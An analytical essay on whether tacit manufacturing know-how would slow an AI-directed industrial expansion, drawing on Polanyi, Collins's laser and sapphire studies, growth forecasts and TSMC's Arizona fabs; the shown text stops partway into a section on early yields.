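# Tacit manufacturing knowledge as an obstacle to AI-directed industrial scale-up

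## What tacit manufacturing knowledge is and why it matters for AI-run industry

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and in some cases cannot. Factories depend on a good deal of it. For example, a machinist hears that a cutting tool is wearing out, and a maintenance crew knows which pump to restart first after a power cut. Codification puts know-how into a form that others can copy without its holder, such as a manual, drawing, recipe or program, but it captures only part of what a workforce knows. The uncodified part causes difficulty when firms move a process to another site or countries try to copy a foreign product. It also matters for AI-directed scale-up, in which AI plans, engineers and supervises the building and running of new industry through human workers or robots, because an AI could read everything published about manufacturing and still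 have no practical experience of it.

Suppose such an AI has to open a plant that casts aluminium pump housings. It has every relevant patent, manual and textbook. It orders the same machines that an established rival uses, hires workers and writes their instructions. The first housings come out full of small holes, and some stick in the mould. The AI can reason about the causes as well as any metallurgist and has listed forty plausible ones. The rival's plant relies on habits, adjustments and lucky circumstances that nobody wrote down, and the new plant lacks them. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and on how fast the AI can close it by asking people, watching them, measuring or running trials.

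Manufacturers see the gap in their yield, the share of units produced that work, and in the length of the ramp-up, the period from a plant's first output to full-volume production at normal yield. If a product passes through *n* steps, and each step independently leaves a fraction *y* of the units sound, the overall yield is *y* to the power *n*. With 100 steps, the overall yield is about 90% if *y* is 99.9%, but about 37% if *y* is 99%. At a 37% yield, a plant must start about 2.7 units for every good one. A newcomer can therefore get nearly everything right and still be far from commercial production.

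Tacit manufacturing knowledge matters now because AI is already strong at cognitive work and may soon be much stronger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They also describe such AI as able to automate all white-collar work. If so, factory-floor know-how would be one of the main things that could slow an industrial explosion, the proposed feedback loop in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots at a rising rate.

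### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and even while holding a wrong theory of it. Polanyi argued that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on the small muscular acts that make it up, and that turning full attention to those acts spoils the performance. Motion studies can identify some of these acts, and Polanyi accepted that this helps in training. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the separate acts must still discover the knack of combining them.

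Recognition works similarly. People can pick out a familiar face at a glance, but their description of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi mentions that the British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and used the resulting picture only as one clue among several. An inspector who rejects a casting on sight but struggles to say what was wrong with it is using the same kind of ability.

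*Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) recounts Polanyi's industrial research and his part-ownership of several patents, and quotes his 1958 book *Personal Knowledge* on making cloth and steel. Polanyi wrote that even in these trades, which have so much explicit science behind them, the efficiency of the labour and the quality of the product depend on know-how that nobody can specify. He was judging from experience, and he did not estimate how much know-how is involved or how long a newcomer would need to acquire it.

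### The TEA laser and the sapphire crystal

Better evidence came from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied people trying to work from documents. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) followed laboratories that wanted to build a TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide) laser. The device sends a very short electrical pulse across gas at ordinary air pressure. The pulse has to excite the gas evenly and finish before the current collapses into an arc, a spark along a single path. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced the laser early in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He later did the same at the North American laboratories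 that had passed the technique to Britain.

Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited a group that already had one, phoned it, or exchanged staff with it. Contact did not guarantee success, and builders often failed after a visit and had to go back or phone again. The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

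The builders could be missing something quite mundane. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a large capacitor. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding it up near the top electrode. Circuit diagrams don't show distance, so someone working from a correct diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the electrode too long. A long lead has high inductance, which slows changes in current, and the laser would not work.

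Sometimes even the source laboratory did not know which details mattered. A physicist at Origin told Collins that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant, and that he had seen this only because of previous experience. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up. Written specifications could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and found the job impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that not knowing rough shapes would do meant losing perhaps six months and £2,000.

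The case is not a clean measurement of tacit knowledge, because people also held back information they could have shared. University groups saw each other as competitors, and some answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. The early articles served mainly to claim priority. A later one was far more detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build from it, but began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Contact was not strictly necessary, either. Origin had nobody to visit when it invented the device, and Collins allowed that others might reinvent it without even reading the literature. The visits demonstrably saved time, which is also what matters in a fast industrial build-out.

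Secrecy played a smaller part in a second case. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes attempts to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, which measures how slowly a struck crystal stops ringing. For about twenty years a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature, and no Western laboratory could come near them. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and then hosted a Russian experimenter in Glasgow for a week, still without success. On his next visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q above 100 million.

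The crystal hangs in a loop of thread or wire, and any friction there drains its energy and lowers the reading. The Glasgow group learned from the visitor to use fine silk instead of steel piano wire, to keep the suspension very short, and to keep making tiny adjustments for days before believing a result. The Russians had mentioned in their own book that a fatty film on the thread was important, but there are no words for the right amount. The visitor would sometimes draw the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to grease it. The Scots copied him and found by trial and error that only some people's skin supplied suitable grease.

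### Four sorts of missing know-how

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays tacit. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on sharing a society's life and judgements. In a reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that people can in principle make the first two kinds explicit, but that nobody can currently foresee how to do so for the third. He counts building a machine that does the job as making the knowledge explicit. Machines can thus take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable stays with people who share the standard. The three kinds usually occur together. Collins adds that much of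 what the laser builders lacked was relational, so somebody could have told them if anybody had realised they needed to know.

Someone starting up a factory needs to know how to get the knowledge they lack, which requires classifying tacit knowledge slightly differently.

*Bodily skill* is tacit knowledge held in trained perception and movement. In the casting plant, a worker sprays the hot mould with release agent, the liquid that stops the metal sticking, and adjusts the stroke according to how the steam looks. Cameras and sensors can record much of this, but if Polanyi is right, a novice who studies the recording will still have to practise. A robot needs only a motion that coats the mould properly, whether or not a person could learn from its program.

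*Unwritten knowledge* is know-how that someone could state but nobody has recorded. For example, a furnace thermometer might read eight degrees high, and every shift might adjust the furnace to compensate. A worker could explain this in one sentence. An AI that can interview a whole workforce at length might collect a great deal of such knowledge, if the workers are still there, are willing to talk, and think to mention such details.

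*Organisational know-how* is spread over a team, its routines and its suppliers, and no single person holds it. For example, machinists who notice odd-looking metal shavings ring the furnace crew, who know which ingot supplier to chase. Each of them could describe his own part, and an outsider could chart the routine, but a new team would still have to learn by working together whose warnings to take seriously. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, the economist Michael Piore describes seeing such know-how form when plants installed new equipment. The machines did not come with the blueprint for running them that he had expected. The engineers or the vendor ran them first and gradually handed over to workers with less formal training, who came to understand the job differently and had great trouble explaining their understanding. The workers often altered the equipment, or the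 way they dealt with colleagues up and down the line. Some of a plant's know-how therefore does not exist until people have run that plant for a while, so an AI could not have collected it beforehand.

An *unrecognised variable* is a condition that affects the product without anyone at the plant knowing. For example, the rival may dilute its release agent with tap water, and something in the local water may change how the film sits on the hot steel. Interviews won't reveal this, but measurement and experiment can, by comparing the two plants and changing one condition at a time. The answer will then fit in a single line of the manual. Good reasoning can shorten the list of things to try, but each trial still requires time to pour the metal and let it cool.

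Secrets differ from all of these because they are know-how that a firm has written down and withholds, so a licence or a theft can deliver them whole. Collins classes secrets as relational tacit knowledge, since they feel the same to an outsider. The difference is large for an AI, because a leaked file would reveal the secret but would not help with the sprayer's manual skill or the tap water.

Economists disagree about whether machines can ever acquire the parts of tacit knowledge that people cannot put into words. According to Piore, David Autor believes that generating and maintaining tacit knowledge is a uniquely human capacity for which machines will never fully substitute. Piore, also an economist, calls that conclusion premature. Language gives some reason to side with Piore. In the sapphire paper, Collins gave forming acceptable sentences as his example of an ability that people pass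 on only through apprenticeship and unconscious emulation. Language models have since learned to do it from text, without anyone setting out the rules for them. But they had an enormous stock of existing text to learn from, and nothing comparable exists for spraying moulds.

In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, the writer Dan Wang separates technology into tools, written instructions and process knowledge, his term for tacit manufacturing knowledge. In a kitchen, the pans and stove are tools and the recipe is the instructions, but a person who has both and has never cooked is unlikely to produce a great dish. Wang's examples of process knowledge in chip-making include how to store the wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips), how to enter a clean room and how much current to use at each stage. He thinks process knowledge matters more than the leading firms'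 tools and intellectual property, since any firm with enough capital can buy the tools.

The AI in the casting plant can buy tools and read instructions, so it lacks only process knowledge. But some of Wang's examples of process knowledge, such as a current setting or a clean-room rule, are easy to write down, and a chipmaker has very likely done so and kept the document to itself. Wang also doesn't estimate how long a capable newcomer would take to catch up. Evidence on that has to come from actual plants, such as those the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has built in Arizona.

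### Rival explanations for a slow start

A plant can open late or have poor yields for reasons unrelated to know-how. Permits can delay a site for years even when every engineer knows exactly what to do. Skilled casters may stand idle because no supplier within reach makes the right alloy. Money can run out halfway through an otherwise normal ramp-up, or an owner may slow the work because demand has fallen. Mistaking any of these problems for a shortage of tacit knowledge would give a false idea of the obstacles an AI would face.

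Missing equipment is harder to distinguish from missing knowledge. Before 1999, Western physicists could not rule out that the Russians had better sapphire, perhaps grown for military use. The Glasgow group then got a similarly high reading from an American-grown crystal, which largely ruled out that explanation. The silk thread was also equipment, but anyone could have bought some. The Glasgow physicists had gone without it because they did not know that it mattered.

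Poor labour relations can be the problem most easily mistaken for a lack of skill. Workers who distrust their managers may know the adjustment that would save a batch and keep it to themselves, or refuse the night shifts that a ramp-up depends on. If yield recovers soon after a settlement, with the same people on the same machines and no new training, the workers already had the know-how.

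## Forecasts of AI-driven industrial growth and what they assume about know-how

Forecasts of how fast AI could expand industry depend on assumptions about how soon new workers and factories become productive. The main forecasts account for tacit knowledge only indirectly, through numbers such as the output of a newly recruited worker or the time between the start of construction and full production. Changing those numbers gives a rough estimate of how much a shortage of know-how would slow this growth.

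### Tenfold output from AI-directed workers

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, who still do the physical work. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and factories. Finally, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows, and might double in number within days or weeks. Forethought presents the note as rough and says it has limited confidence in the methods.

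The AI-directed human stage needs no new hardware, so it would probably come first. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: individual workers become about twice as productive, organisations become about three times as productive, and the manual workforce roughly doubles because AI has taken over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to 10. The first figure comes from studies in which the best workers at a firm produced 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the second from a similar comparison between firms. Know-how might reach workers through phones they carry, whose cameras and microphones would let an AI watch the job and give specific advice in real time.

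All three gains depend on how much know-how that advice can convey, and the doubled workforce depends on it most. Forethought counts each former office worker as a full addition to the manual workforce. In the casting plant, a former accountant guided by a voice in his ear would have to spray moulds as well as an experienced sprayer does. Trials of AI instruction provide direct evidence on whether this works. The gap between average and excellent workers probably comes partly from the order of tasks and from mistakes, which advice can improve, and partly from touch, which it may help less.

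The threefold gap between firms is harder to interpret. It persists even though competitors have always had good reason to copy the best-run firms, which suggests that organisational know-how is hard to transfer. But an AI could watch every worker in a plant all day, which no consultant has ever been able to do, so it might transfer that know-how more easily.

If instruction delivers only half of each gain, workers become 1.5 times as productive, organisations become twice as productive, and the doubled workforce counts as 1.5 because new recruits work half as well as existing staff. Output then rises 4.5-fold instead of 12-fold. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that tacit knowledge could cut the estimate by more than half and still leave a very large increase.

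Forethought estimates that, in the robot stage, the stock of robots could double in about a year using today's physical technology, although a closing passage gives "a few years" instead. The most recent doubling took six years. One way to reach the estimate starts from the value of American manufacturers' buildings and machines, which is about twice the value they produce in a year. Factories that made only more factories could therefore copy themselves in about two years, and superhuman management might cut that time by a factor of two to four.

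The other route is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and outperforms the average labourer would do about $240,000 of work a year, which repays its cost in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and building them quickly raises the cost further. They then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace the human planning and engineering that now account for part of a robot's cost.

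Both calculations use figures from established businesses. The American factories in the first have mostly been running for years, and their staff have long since solved problems like sticking moulds and inaccurate thermometers. Forethought in effect assumes that a factory built by robots will match them soon after it opens and then surpass them.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, published a more detailed forecast in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. Binder replaces human labour in the tables with robots and computers and asks how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

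In the simplest case, a dollar's worth of machinery produces *g* dollars' worth of new machinery each year, after replacing whatever wears out. The economy grows at the continuous rate *g* and doubles every 0.69/*g* years. With hundreds of industries, *g* has the same meaning, but calculating it requires finding the mix in which all of them can expand together. Binder calculates a *g* of 0.56 a year if equipment runs for its present hours, which would double the economy in about 15 months, and 0.79 if it runs around the clock, which would double it in about 10.5 months.

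The United States is far from that mix, because it makes a lot of consumer goods and services but few of the machines that make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) models the changeover in 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides at each moment how much capacity to use and where to invest, while people continue to consume at least as much as they do now. The paper tracks energy production because everything needs energy and because it expands more slowly than the other key sectors. With plausible building times and savings rates, energy production first doubles in roughly four to five years, then doubles again in about half that time. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year if the equipment runs day and night.

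Binder assumes that every sector keeps the techniques it uses today and that only the workers change. This is cautious about invention, since it rules out better methods, but generous about know-how, since it lets a steelworks that robots build in the third year get as much from its equipment as existing American steelworks do. He also assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers is already complete.

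### Slow ramp-up as extra building time

Binder's model includes a construction lag but no ramp-up. Investment uses steel and machinery immediately, and the new capacity appears later, all at once and fully working. A slow ramp-up has a similar effect, since it also ties up equipment that is not yet producing. The results below, from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, are for an economy that invests half its output and runs its equipment around the clock.

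| Average lag before new capital works | Energy output reaches 2 times today's | Energy output reaches 4 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |

An extra half-year of lag delays the first doubling by a year and a half. The delay is longer than the added lag because each generation of machines has to wait before it can help build the next. Binder found that doubling time rises roughly linearly with the lag. If that holds for lags longer than one year, an average lag of two years would push the first doubling to about year nine.

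A plant whose output climbs steadily from zero to full volume over a year loses half a year's production, so the ramp-up sets production back about as much as a half-year delay. Going from the middle row of the table to the bottom one is therefore like adding a year-long ramp-up to every new plant in the country. That would be a serious hindrance but would not prevent an industrial explosion.

Losses from ramp-up could be larger than Binder's model implies, for two reasons. First, in an economy that doubles every year, about half of all equipment is less than a year old, so about half of industry would be in its difficult first year at any time. The model relies on American statistics from an economy with far fewer new plants, so they barely reflect ramp-up. Second, a plant in ramp-up scraps much of what it makes, which wastes materials such as aluminium, while idle capital in the model wastes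 none.

The bigger omission is the possibility that some plants never reach a good yield. With a pure delay, every plant eventually works. If plants throughout the economy instead got stuck at half their planned output while using the same inputs, their machinery would still wear out at the same rate, so growth would fall by at least half and the doubling time would at least double for as long as the problem lasted.

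Failure in a few critical industries is more likely than failure everywhere, and an analysis of 71 broad sectors would not reveal it. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggested that the most advanced chips could be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital, but added that he had not looked closely and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector. A small share is reassuring only if money can buy more output. If nobody at a new fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) can raise the yield, robots elsewhere will lack controllers, however small a share of the economy chips are.

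*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder. The person who posted it to another forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair. Binder's calculation of how fast industry could grow if the factories work is very useful, but it doesn't show whether they would work.

### How fast people have scaled up production

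Past human scale-ups give some idea of realistic delays. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if funding were unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles. These estimates include the time needed to install precision equipment, develop the process and prepare workers to run it. But the Shanghai figure ends at trial production, when ramp-up begins, so it leaves out much of the period in which missing know-how would become apparent.

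Denain and Rivière also compared annual growth in output before and after sudden surges in demand, mostly in wartime:

| Product | Yearly growth before the surge | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold |
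| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold |

These rates are impressive, but few of the producers started without relevant know-how. Governments redirected existing industries, and car factories switched to making military vehicles. Much of the workforce presumably already had years of experience cutting, joining and assembling metal.

Synthetic rubber is a better comparison for an AI entering an unfamiliar industry. The United States started with almost no production and took four years to build the industry, even with massive government funding and wartime urgency. Denain and Rivière do not divide those years between construction, shortages of materials and learning how to run the plants, so the lack of know-how accounts for at most four years of delay. That a whole industry was built in that time is encouraging for anyone who expects a fast build-out.

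Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year is plausible within three years of a huge rise in demand. Manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. The tightest constraint is the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Present output would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. Chinese firms are already disrupting the reducer industry, even though the gears need tolerances of micrometres and Japanese producers have more experience making them. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold expansion is plausible if demand is strong enough. The Chinese firms are in the same industrial clusters as their suppliers and customers, which lets them correct mistakes quickly.

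Their report assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers are in charge. They suggest that most jobs in the new factories would not require advanced skills, so firms could train people during construction. That is reasonable if experienced engineers are available to do the training. An AI without industrial experience would have to hire those engineers or manage without them. The estimates therefore show what is possible when the know-how is already available, although a more capable planner might still exceed them.

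### Can an AI pick up the missing know-how?

People who expect a fast build-out have answers to the worry about tacit knowledge, one of which starts from remote work. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI that can do every remote job must already be good at spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning as it goes, and that such an AI could learn to operate machinery. Remote work also involves a lot of tacit knowledge. For example, a mechanical engineer working from home has to learn which drawings the workshop will misread, and she can't learn this from a manual.

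This is a good argument that such an AI would have the aptitude, but it would still lack the particular facts and skills, like a brilliant new employee on the first morning. Feedback is also slower in a factory. A programmer finds out in seconds whether a change worked, while the casting plant has to pour metal and wait, and a fault in a pump housing may take months of use to appear.

Copying is, I think, a stronger point in the optimists' favour.

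Human apprentices learn one at a time, and each laboratory in Collins's study of the TEA laser had to repeat much of the last one's trouble. Once an AI has learned to run a process, its owner can copy what it learned to every other plant. Forethought makes a related point about cognitive work, which millions of copies of a trained system can do in parallel. Copies might also save some of the time that human teams spend learning whose warnings to take seriously.

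Copying does not speed up the first plant, though, and it works best when the plants are alike. A spraying program that works at one site may fail at another with different tap water, and if nobody has recognised that the water matters, nobody can warn the second site. An AI that directs many plants could discover such variables by comparing the plants' records. Most of the work of acquiring know-how would then happen at the first few plants of each type, which is much better than repeating it at every plant.

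Another argument is that text and video already contain more factory know-how than people suppose. This is plausible for some kinds of know-how. A clear photograph of a working TEA laser would have saved several physicists a lot of frustration by showing the frame that held the capacitor near the electrode. But video doesn't record how hard a worker pushes or how hot the steel is, and much of the best footage would come from plants whose owners don't publish it. Davidson and Hadshar themselves expect physical work to be automated later than office work, partly because data on physical tasks is scarce and expensive to collect. The argument deserves little weight until somebody measures what the recordings contain.

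Human workers would also still be available. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. This is right if workers are interchangeable, but the last tasks to be automated may well be ones that take years to learn, such as diagnosing a fault in an old furnace. After a twentyfold expansion, veterans of that job could teach newcomers with AI's help, but there would be at least nineteen newcomers for each veteran.

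### Designing the skill out

The remaining answer is to change the work so that it no longer needs the skill. In *Toward deep automation*, the engineer Eric Drexler argues against picturing automated factories as full of humanoid robots. Mass production already relies on simple machines that each make one motion, very fast. If a product needs 1,000 motions, and a single-motion device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, then a chain of 1,000 devices costs as much as ten robots and does the work of 10,000. It therefore produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

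In Drexler's scenario, engineers would design the product and the machines that make it together, so that nothing on the line required dexterity. Someone would still have to assemble the one-off production machinery. Drexler accepts that this is among the hardest work to automate, but he thinks it matters little because it is seldom done. He considers AI that can design machines the key capability, and AI that controls robots secondary.

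Drexler's approach would remove the need for much of the bodily skill. In the casting plant, a fixed row of nozzles could coat the mould, so the sprayer's eye for steam would no longer matter, though the tap water still would. But nobody has experience running a newly designed line, and Piore saw that some know-how forms only when people start running new equipment. Losses also multiply from step to step, so a line of 1,000 steps reaches a 99% yield only if each step succeeds 99.999% of the time. Redesign therefore replaces a shortage of skilled workers with a lot of debugging. That would probably suit an AI that is good at measurement and reasoning, but it would have to allow time for the debugging.

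The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that robots can do without a sense of touch. He argues that human dexterity depends on rich tactile sensing, with some 17,000 receptors in the skin of the hand, and that current methods of training humanoid robots do not even try to reproduce it. Binder replies that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that an intelligent operator can do a great deal with a crude gripper. Brooks's objection is strongest for work done out of sight, such as plugging in a connector behind a panel, where a person relies on touch alone. Designers of a new plant could put connectors where a camera can see them, so the problem would arise mostly with old equipment.

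### Whether intelligence can replace trial and error

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama raises a broader objection in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, where he argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what currently limits economic growth. Designers have always had to try things, watch them fail and modify them, and he believes that no superintelligence could simulate how material objects behave. Firms that make physical things also reach diminishing returns sooner than software firms do. He adds that politics often blocks projects that engineers already understand, such as municipal water systems, though that is a different obstacle from missing know-how.

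Fukuyama is right that trials take time, but an AI could reduce their number without a perfect simulation. In the casting plant, the AI had a list of forty possible causes. If only one is responsible, and the plant can correct any group of them at once, testing half the remaining causes each time will find it in at most six trials. Ranking the causes with a rough simulation might reduce that number further. The method fails if the real cause is missing from the list or if several causes interact, and the AI must then measure things it had no reason to suspect. Fukuyama's argument also applies mainly to new products, since an AI that copies an existing factory at least knows that the process can work.

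Other critics think the forecasts are too slow. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), expects a large population of superhuman AIs to develop, within a year or two, molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel close to the speed of light. Epoch AI objects that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It wants researchers to choose a technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate the time or resources needed to build it. The same exercise would be useful for ordinary factories.

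In the online discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader called the forecast "systematically too slow" and said that it underrated superintelligence. A co-author replied that they had assumed AI no stronger than top human experts. He added that the estimate was also biased toward fast growth, because it implicitly assumed that robots reinvest all their output. At today's reinvestment rate of about 20%, doubling would take five times as long.

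Costs fall along a learning curve as a firm's total output grows. Another reader expected a superintelligence to learn more from each unit and so to need far fewer units. The author guessed that it might learn ten times as much per unit, which would bring a large one-off gain followed by improvement at the usual pace. The reader replied that modern engineers can build a rope bridge that holds on the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author conceded that the advantage could be far greater than tenfold.

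Neither of them had data for a superintelligence, and nobody else does yet. The bridge is a favourable example, because engineers already know the strength of rope and can measure the chasm. An AI would have the same advantage with factory problems that follow from known physics and conditions it has measured, but much less with problems caused by something nobody has thought to measure. The records of real plants are the best guide to how often that happens.

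## TSMC's factories in Arizona

A leading-edge fab makes the most advanced chips that anyone can produce in volume. Its machines deposit thin films on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them, etch away the unwanted material, and repeat the cycle until the wafer has gone through about a thousand steps. The finest patterns need lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which China is trying to build for itself. Overhead rails carry the wafers between machines, so staff rarely handle them. Staff keep the equipment running, trace faults and adjust settings. This work takes less physical skill than spraying moulds, but more judgement about what is causing a problem.

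In 2020 TSMC agreed to build such a fab in Phoenix, Arizona. The project is a strong test of whether manufacturing know-how can be transferred, because several of the usual obstacles were missing. TSMC owned the process, so nobody was withholding information from it. It could buy machines from its usual suppliers and send as many of its own engineers as it liked. Its motives were partly political. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh told the news site Rest of World that TSMC needs Phoenix only to stop the American government from turning against it. But the company had pledged $12 billion and still had good reason to make the fab work.

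TSMC's success in Arizona is harder to interpret than a failure would have been, because its experienced staff may have been the reason for it. If TSMC had failed even with those staff, that would have strongly suggested that an AI would struggle to do the same without them.

### WaferTech

TSMC had already tried to run a plant in the United States, WaferTech in Camas, Washington, which it set up in 1996 as a joint venture with three of its customers, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, expected costs to be similar to Taiwan's, and later called that expectation "extremely naive". Nearly every cost exceeded the estimates, and relations between the plant's managers and headquarters became strained. TSMC put a senior vice president in charge of stabilising the project. WaferTech took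 four years to reach normal operation, and its profit margin on identical products stayed 20 to 25% lower than in Taiwan.

Missing know-how can explain at most those four years, and probably less, since Chang also blamed costs, people and culture. The lower margin could simply reflect higher American wages, but the accounts would have looked much the same if staff at Camas had never learned some of the Taiwanese plants' working habits.

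### Six hundred trainees in Tainan

TSMC began training workers for its Arizona factories long before it had a building for them. From April 2021 it brought about 600 American recruits to Fab 18 in Tainan, its most advanced mass-production plant. The programme lasted 12 to 18 months, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab*, which drew on interviews with trainees and managers in 2022. Many of the recruits had just left university, and most spoke no Chinese.

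Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees of the Arizona plant, American and Taiwanese, and published a much less favorable account in 2024. Meetings, production guidelines and conversations between engineers in Tainan were nearly all in Mandarin or Taiwanese. TSMC intended to pair every American with a Taiwanese partner, but the partners were often too busy to translate, or had just come from other production lines and did not know the process well. One manager told a trainee to follow the daily handover meetings by looking at the slides. Because staff could not upload work documents to Google, an engineer tried copying the Chinese characters into a handwriting-recognition program.

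The trainees also said they mostly watched and rarely got to handle a problem themselves. An engineer whom Rest of World calls Bruce compared this to watching a teacher solve 500 problems on the blackboard and then failing the test. One American said managers in Arizona kept giving the important tasks to Taiwanese colleagues. If Polanyi was right that a learner has to discover the knack by doing the work, the trainees would have learned much less from a year of watching than from a year of doing the work themselves.

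Rest of World's interviewees included many people who had resigned, so they were probably unhappier than the average trainee. AmCham Taiwan's interviewees described supportive supervisors and working weeks of 40 to 45 hours, but they too said translation errors had made their tasks harder to learn.

An AI would have had some advantages over these trainees, such as being able to read the guidelines in Chinese and follow every meeting on every shift. It would still have needed permission to work on real faults, and the plant's records may have been unreliable. Five former American employees told Rest of World that TSMC engineers sometimes falsified test data, or selected the best results, to satisfy managers and customers. TSMC did not respond to the site's questions. If the allegation is true, an AI that learned from the records would learn errors that an experienced colleague might know to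 ignore.

### From construction site to volume production

In December 2022 TSMC celebrated the arrival of the first machines in Phoenix, from long-standing suppliers such as ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. It planned to start production at the first fab in 2024 and at a second in 2026.

In July 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that production at the first fab would slip to 2025. He blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip plant, and TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help and to train local workers. Construction unions complained of safety hazards and asked whether TSMC was looking for an excuse to import cheap labour. In December 2023 the unions reached a deal with TSMC, which agreed to develop a training programme, be open about site safety and focus on hiring locally. By April 2024 the fab was making engineering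 wafers, prototypes used to prepare for commercial production.

Sources disagree about when the first fab opened. Rest of World gives 2025, because that was still the official target when its article appeared. The fab began volume production earlier, in late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* and GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). That was still the year TSMC had originally promised, so the actual delay was less than a year.

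Building and equipping the fab took about three years, but volume production began only a little over half a year after the engineering wafers. The people who would run the process were ready before the building was. Rest of World found that some of TSMC's production engineers in Phoenix worked remotely for Fab 18, joining its meetings late at night. Others supervised construction crews, and some ended up collecting rubbish in clean-room suits and hard hats. This is good evidence that process know-how did not delay the opening.

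### The yield figure and the size of a chip

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC Arizona, said the fab's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had earlier called the American effort to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility", although he was talking mainly about cost.

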